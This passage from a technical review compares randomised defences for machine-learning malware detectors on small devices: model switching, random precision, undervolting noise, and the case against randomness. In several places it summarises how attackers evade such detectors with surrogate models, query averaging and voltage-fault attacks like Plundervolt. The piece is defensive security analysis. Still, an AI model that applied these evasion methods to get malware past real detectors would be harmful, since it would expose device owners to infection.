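The table shows accuracy under attack when the attacker can change every pixel slightly. Each method used adversarial training.

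| Image dataset | Single network | Random pair, earlier attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The random pair did worse than the single network on all four datasets. The second network in each pair was trained only on images that fooled the first, and was the weaker of the two. Using it even a tenth of the time made the system easier to attack.

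Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on images made to fool the others, so attacks transferred poorly. But the ensemble was only 14.9% accurate under ARC, compared with 43.4% under the earlier attack, because ARC found single images that fooled most of the networks. To test whether a pool is secure, a designer therefore has to look for malware that evades several base detectors at once, since checking whether malware made for one evades the others can miss it.

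These attacks used the gradients of image networks, which decision trees don't have, and changed pixels freely, which isn't possible with malware. Rashid and Such tested moving target defences on Android and Windows malware, where attackers are limited in what they can add to or remove from a program. Their attackers did not know that the target was switching between models. The weaker attacker saw only the detector's verdicts and knew roughly what kind of features it used.

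Their attack trains several surrogates of different types and makes an evasive sample for one of them. It then reverses any changes that would break the malware and tests the sample on the other surrogates. Only samples that evade a set share of the surrogates, such as 75%, go to the real detector, because they are more likely to evade whichever model the system picks. They report high evasion rates, sometimes with surrogates trained on no more than 100 samples, and an improvement of up to 50% over earlier attacks. They also show that attackers can sometimes discover some of a defence's settings and how it produces its answers. The attacks changed feature vectors rather than real programs, under rules meant to preserve the malware's function, so the reported rates may overstate how often real malware would evade detection.

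### Choosing the switching probabilities

Equal probabilities are rarely the best choice. Suppose detector A catches 60% of the malware made to evade B, B catches 80% of the malware made to evade A, and neither catches malware made to evade itself. If the system picks A with probability p, it catches 0.8(1 − p) of the malware aimed at A and 0.6p of the malware aimed at B. With p = 0.5, the attacker aims at B and the system catches 30%. With p = 0.57, the system catches about 34% of either kind, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

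This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. In their 2022 paper, Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues set RHMD's probabilities using a version of the game that covers both ordinary and evasive malware. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues report that, with the new probabilities, RHMD caught more than 45% of the ordinary malware and 30% of the evasive malware that the original missed. If the original missed 20% of evasive malware, for example, the new version would miss 14%. *Salus*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, uses the same kind of game to choose which hardware events to monitor when the processor can count only a few.

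*StratDef* (2022) applies strategic switching to Android and Windows malware detection and can change its strategy with the threat level. Its designers report accuracy gains of over 50% in their own tests.

The calculated probabilities can be wrong if the attacks used to calculate them are weak. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that their random pairs did best against the earlier attack when the system picked the stronger network about 90% of the time. Against ARC, the best choice on CIFAR-10 was to pick that network every time, which means not switching at all.

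### Random precision

A device can also vary a single network by changing the precision of its arithmetic. Double-Win Quant, a defence for image classifiers, picks the precision at random for each input. The defence relies on evasive inputs transferring poorly between precisions, as DeepFool's images did in Costa and Pinto's tests.

An adaptive attacker would use an attack that works at several precisions. AutoAttack's images fooled Costa and Pinto's full-precision and 8-bit networks almost equally well, so choosing between those two at random would have given almost no protection. Dbouk and Shanbhag list EMPIR, an ensemble that gets its variety from extremely low-precision networks, among the defences that stronger attacks later broke. EMPIR doesn't switch at random, but its failure shows that differences in precision alone don't stop an attacker from fooling every network in an ensemble.

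Random precision needs little extra memory if the device derives the lower-precision weights from the stored ones by dropping bits. The method may suit malware detectors less well than image classifiers, because very low precision reduced accuracy much more in Gorsline and colleagues' test with two features than in their test with images.

### Different models on different devices

A manufacturer could instead give each device one fixed model but use different models across its products. An attacker who buys a camera can still copy the detector in that camera, but malware made to evade it may fail on others. If the manufacturer distributes K models evenly, and evasive malware made for one model transfers to another with probability t, the share of devices it evades is

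1/K + (1 − 1/K)·t.

With a transfer rate of 40%, which is within the range Debicha and colleagues measured on network traffic, ten models would reduce the share from 100% to 46%, and a hundred would reduce it only to about 41%. Making the models less alike therefore helps more than adding more of them. Models trained on the same features with different random starting points would probably be too similar. Tang and colleagues' 840 possible combinations of processor events and sample lengths offer more variety, but many of them overlap.

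The attacker can buy several devices, or download several firmware versions, and design malware that evades all their models. Malware could also carry several evasive versions of itself and choose one after identifying which model the device runs. The manufacturer has to test the false-positive rate of every model and track which device runs which model. As with random audits, though, detection on some devices can help protect the rest.

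New models can also arrive with updates. Rashid and Such describe hybrid defences that keep giving the same answers until a condition is met, such as a limit on queries, and then generate new models. Most small devices can't train a model, so the nearest equivalent is an update from the manufacturer that contains a new one. Khasawneh and colleagues suggest drawing the pool of detectors at random from a large set of features and window lengths and changing it over time, but they did not test this.

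How much this helps depends on how often updates arrive, and a device that never receives them gets no benefit. Suppose the attacker needs two days to evade each new model, and malware that evaded the old model doesn't evade the new one. The malware is then detectable for about 7% of the time with monthly updates and 29% with weekly updates. Even a short period may be enough for the detector to find malware already installed on the device.

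### Memory on a small device

In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam and colleagues measured each base detector at 71 KB, so six would take 426 KB, more than the total flash storage of the Arduino board described earlier. Random selection added little time on their Intel laptop processor. A decision took 7.0 microseconds with one detector, 7.7 with a pool of two and 7.8 with a pool of four.

The memory needed depends mostly on the type of model. A linear detector with 20 features needs 21 four-byte numbers, so six such detectors take about 500 bytes. The estimates below are for a 26 KB network like the one on the ESP32.

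| Method | Storage for models |
|---|---|
| One fixed detector | 26 KB |
| Random choice among six networks | 156 KB, plus a few bytes for the probabilities |
| Random precision | About 26 KB |
| A different model on each device | 26 KB |
| A new model with each update | 26 KB, or 52 KB while the device keeps the old one as a backup |

Base detectors with different features also need more working memory. If three traffic detectors each use ten features and share none, a table of 1,000 connections grows from 40 to 120 KB. The device can avoid this by picking a detector when each connection opens and storing only the features that detector needs. It keeps the same detector for the whole connection, so malware that evades that detector can't be caught until it opens another connection.

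## Adding random noise to one detector

A device can also make a single detector unpredictable by adding random noise to its calculations. In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam and colleagues lower the processor's voltage while a hardware malware detector runs, so that some of the detector's multiplications give wrong results. Unlike RHMD, which switches between detectors, this design stores only one model.

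### How a lower voltage causes random errors

A processor has to finish each step of a calculation within one clock cycle. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give a standard approximation for the delay of a logic gate:

delay ∝ V / (V − Vₜ)^α.

Here V is the supply voltage, Vₜ is the voltage at which a transistor switches on, and α is usually between 1 and 2. For example, with Vₜ = 0.4 volts and α = 1.5, lowering V from 1.18 to 1.05 volts increases the delay by about 17%. If the clock speed stays the same, the slowest signals may arrive too late, and the processor then records a wrong bit.

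Islam and colleagues lowered the voltage of an Intel laptop processor one millivolt (mV) at a time. Multiplications began to fail at 103 to 145 mV below normal, depending on the numbers being multiplied. When the team repeated the same multiplication, different bits failed on different runs. The sign and the eight lowest bits never failed. Additions, subtractions and bitwise operations didn't fail either, probably because their circuits are simpler.

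Suppose one product in a detector's score should be 3,000, but the bit worth 512 flips from 1 to 0 and the product becomes 2,488. A program that would have scored 300 above the threshold now passes as benign, while one 2,000 above it is still flagged. The noise shifts the decision boundary a little each time and mostly affects programs close to it.

The method depends on multiplications, so it should have no effect on a decision tree, which only compares numbers. It may also add little noise to an 8-bit neural network, because the product of two 8-bit integers fits in 16 bits, and the lowest 8 never failed on the laptop. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that models whose numbers are very close to zero get no protection.

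### Results at a 10% fault rate

The detector was a small neural network that used instruction frequencies from 3,000 malicious and 600 benign Windows programs. At a fault rate of 10%, it lost about 2% of its accuracy on unmodified programs.

The attacker trained three types of surrogate on the detector's outputs, using programs from either the detector's training set or a separate collection. In the table, copying accuracy is how often the surrogate and the detector agree, and evasion success is the share of malware made with the surrogate that also evades the detector.

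| Surrogate and programs used | Copying accuracy, without → with noise | Evasion success, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, detector's programs | 99% → 86% | 84% → 5.85% |
| Neural network, separate programs | 99% → 75.5% | 81.2% → 4.17% |
| Logistic regression, detector's programs | 92% → 76% | 72% → 9.7% |
| Logistic regression, separate programs | 92% → 71% | 70.5% → 4.32% |
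| Decision tree, detector's programs | 92% → 70% | 33% → 6.15% |
| Decision tree, separate programs | 92% → 68% | 31.25% → 5.81% |

An attacker could probably make a better copy than these by ignoring the detector's answers and training a model on the programs' true labels. In a 2021 preprint of the work, Islam and colleagues report that the detector is 92.7% accurate without noise, so it should be about 90.7% accurate with noise. If the attacker's model is also 92.7% accurate, it and the noisy detector can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most 7.3% + 9.3% = 16.6% of programs. They would therefore agree on at least 83%, more than the 75.5% that the neural surrogate reached with separate programs.

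The preprint also applies the theorem used for RHMD and concludes that the detector can still be copied as long as the noise barely reduces accuracy, so better copies may be possible.

The detector became harder to copy as the fault rate rose, but it also made more mistakes, so evasive malware succeeded more often. Islam and colleagues consider fault rates above 20% impractical. Noise hardly slowed detection at a fault rate of 10%, where the share of malware caught within 500 observation windows fell from 85.7% to 84.4%.

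### Sources of randomness and what they cost

The team also estimated what it would take to add noise in software after every multiply-and-add operation. A true random number generator gets its numbers from an unpredictable physical process, while a pseudo-random generator calculates them from a starting value called a seed.

| Source of noise | Effect on decision time | Effect on energy or power |
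|---|---|---|
| Lower voltage | None | About 15% less power |
| Pseudo-random generator | About 4 times | About 5.7 times the energy |
| True random generator | About 62 times | About 112 times the energy |

These multiples are less of a problem because the detector is fast to begin with. A decision took 7 microseconds on the laptop, so it would take about 28 microseconds with the pseudo-random generator and 430 with the true random generator. A detector that makes one decision every 10 milliseconds would use about 0.3% of the processor's time with the pseudo-random generator and 4% with the true one. The delays would be longer on a slower embedded chip, and the extra energy use would matter more on a battery-powered device.

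Most of this work comes from drawing so many random numbers. The preprint's network has 50 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, so each decision takes about 2,550 multiplications. A designer could instead add one random number to the final score. This would move the threshold up and down without changing the shape of the boundary. Islam and colleagues do not report testing this option. With a pseudo-random generator, each device would also need its own secret seed, as with random audits.

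Some forms of noise that need little computation protect only against attacks that use the detector's scores. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply an image classifier's raw scores by a random factor before converting them to probabilities. This leaves the predicted label unchanged, and they state that the method doesn't work against attacks that use only labels. It would therefore not protect a device that reveals only its verdict, such as by lighting an LED or blocking a program.

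The 15% power saving from a lower voltage applies only while the detector runs, since the rest of the software needs the normal voltage to work reliably. If detection accounts for 5% of a device's energy use, the total saving is less than 1%.

### Whether real chips produce enough noise

Islam and colleagues measured faults on the laptop, then used software to inject faults with a similar pattern into the neural network. They ran the security tests with these injected faults, not on an undervolted processor.

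The preprint suggests that a real processor may not reach a 10% fault rate. At 107 mV below normal, the laptop made about one error in a billion multiplications. At 115 mV below, it made one in 100,000. Lowering the voltage too far crashed the system. With one error in 100,000, the network would make about one faulty multiplication every 39 decisions. A 10% rate, if it refers to multiplications, would mean about 255 faults in every decision.

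The later paper reports more faults at a slower clock speed and a voltage 130 mV below normal. Each output bit was wrong a few hundredths of a percent of the time, so at most a few percent of multiplications were faulty.

Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) had similar difficulties in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*. They tried to lower the voltage of a reprogrammable chip that ran image classifiers, but the control software kept crashing in the voltage range that produced errors, so they too injected the errors.

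Omidi and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind *Stochastic-HMDs*, tested a real Nvidia graphics processor at its lowest stable voltage. Nearly all the errors were in the bits that hold a number's fine detail. A trained image classifier was almost exactly as accurate as at normal voltage because the individual errors were too small to change its predictions. Graphics processors differ from laptop and IoT processors, but this result is a good reason to doubt that the simulated noise would appear on real devices.

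The team therefore lowered the voltage only during training, which made three image classifiers more resistant to PGD attacks. The finished model runs at normal voltage and needs no special support from the device. It is also deterministic, so an attacker can copy it with the usual methods.

Even on a chip that produces enough errors, the designer has to control the voltage precisely. On the laptop, a change of 8 mV raised the fault rate 10,000-fold, or about tenfold for every 2 mV. The right setting differs between chips and changes with temperature, so Islam and colleagues recommend calibrating each device and adjusting the voltage as the temperature changes. This would be a lot of work for the maker of a cheap outdoor camera. Many microcontrollers also let software choose from only a few voltages, if any.

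It is also unclear how random the errors are. Majumdar and colleagues cite evidence that the locations of errors differ between chips but stay the same on any one chip. Islam and colleagues found that the failing bits varied between runs on one processor. Both can be true if the same circuits tend to fail but do so at unpredictable moments. If the errors repeated exactly, each device's detector would be deterministic and slightly different from those on other devices.

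Differences between devices could still be useful. Majumdar and colleagues run each input once at normal voltage and once at low voltage, and flag it if the answers differ. In a simulation, they made evasive images on one device and tested them on another with a different error pattern. The defence flagged 81% of the images at an error rate of 0.2% and 98% at 1%. However, the attacker had no access to the target device, and running the model twice increased energy use by about 70%.

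### Voltage control as an attack route

Malware that can control the voltage could raise it back to normal, which removes the noise and makes the detector deterministic again, or lower it further, which may crash the device or make the detector useless. Islam and colleagues suggest running the detector in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor protected from the operating system, and giving that area sole control of the voltage. Alternatively, the detector could be a separate circuit with its own voltage regulator.

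Attackers have already used voltage changes to break into trusted execution environments. Plundervolt, an attack that Murdock and colleagues published in 2020, used the same Intel voltage setting as *Stochastic-HMDs*. An attacker who controlled the operating system could lower the voltage to cause errors inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, and use the wrong results to recover encryption keys. Tang and colleagues demonstrated a related attack, CLKSCREW, on an ARM phone in 2017.

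Intel responded to Plundervolt with updates that lock the voltage at its default setting. This protects SGX, but it would also stop software from lowering the voltage to add noise. The version with its own regulator avoids this conflict, but only a chip maker could build it.

### Repeated queries and repeated checks

An attacker can remove much of the noise by submitting the same input several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose that each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of five answers are wrong is

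10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

An attacker who owns the device can easily make five times as many queries. The attacker in the RHMD experiments could collect about a million verdicts in two minutes, so five million would take about ten. Inputs close to the boundary need many more queries. If an answer is wrong 45% of the time, it takes about 540 queries to bring the chance of a wrong majority below 1%.

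Islam and colleagues report no test in which the attacker repeats queries, so their results don't show how well Stochastic-HMD withstands averaging. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated such an attacker against another randomised detector. The attacker submitted each input several times and discarded inputs that got inconsistent answers, which raised the effective attack rate by 16.7%.

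Repetition also helps an attacker who needs to get past the detector only once. If malware has a 5% chance of evading detection on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The same arithmetic favours the defender when malware has to pass every check. Malware that passes each check with 90% probability passes 50 in a row with probability

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

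Noise is therefore a poor fit if an attacker can resubmit a file to a scanner that checks it once and then lets it run. It suits a hardware malware detector better, because the detector keeps checking a program as it runs.

However, the detector also checks benign programs repeatedly. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 checks produce at least one false alarm about 39% of the time. A designer could have the detector raise an alarm only when at least four of the 50 checks give suspicious results. Under the same assumptions, this rule catches 75% of the malware in the example and flags only 0.16% of benign programs.

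An attacker can respond by adding more instructions to the malware, moving it further from the decision boundary so that noise rarely changes the verdict. If the malware then passes each check 99.9% of the time, it has a 95% chance of passing all 50. The added instructions also make the malware run more slowly.

A designer can stop attackers from averaging repeated answers by making the noise depend on the input. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying classifiers, always gives the same altered answer to the same input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. But this makes some errors permanent, so a malicious file that passed a malware detector once would always pass. An attacker might also get fresh noise by changing an unimportant part of the file.

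### The case against random defences

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that designers should avoid randomness where possible. They call the advantage of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a random detector catches a piece of malware with probability p on each attempt, it catches all N attempts with probability p^N. A deterministic detector with the same average accuracy always gives the same answer for the same malware, so resubmitting it doesn't help.

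Randomised smoothing is an image defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. In tests, the random version, which used new noise for each prediction, did worse against repeated attack attempts than a deterministic version that reused the same noise. This was true at every setting tested, including the usual 100 copies per prediction.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker who doesn't rely on retries. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to randomised smoothing with at least five copies, or to a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model. But DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, was 88% accurate under attack with random noise and 67% accurate with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between three patterns matched the random version. They emphasise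 that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, but the 21-point gap shows that some variation helped.

The argument about retries holds only if failed attempts take little effort and carry little risk. That is true on a device the attacker has bought, but often not on someone else's. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the attacker fails 19 times on average before succeeding, and each failure may set off an alarm. If the attacker tries the same malware once on each of 1,000 devices, it gets into about 50 and is detected on the other 950. With a deterministic detector, malware that passes on a purchased device gets into all 1,000 without raising an alarm.

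Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness helps against black-box attacks that rely on queries, the kind an attacker would use if they couldn't read the firmware. Dashtbani and colleagues go further, arguing that random defences can be safer than deterministic ones. They attacked AAA, a deterministic defence that distorts scores to lead attackers in the wrong direction. Their attack reversed direction whenever it stopped making progress, which raised its success rate by more than 35%. They also report that attacks on their own random defence needed many more queries when they used averaging.

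Randomness also makes a defence harder to evaluate, because it can cause gradient masking and testers often have to design a new attack for each type of noise. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a deterministic version. This would be easy for Stochastic-HMD because software already injects the faults. Its developers could use the same faults for every decision, repeat the copying and evasion attacks, and compare the results with those of an attacker who averages the random detector's answers.
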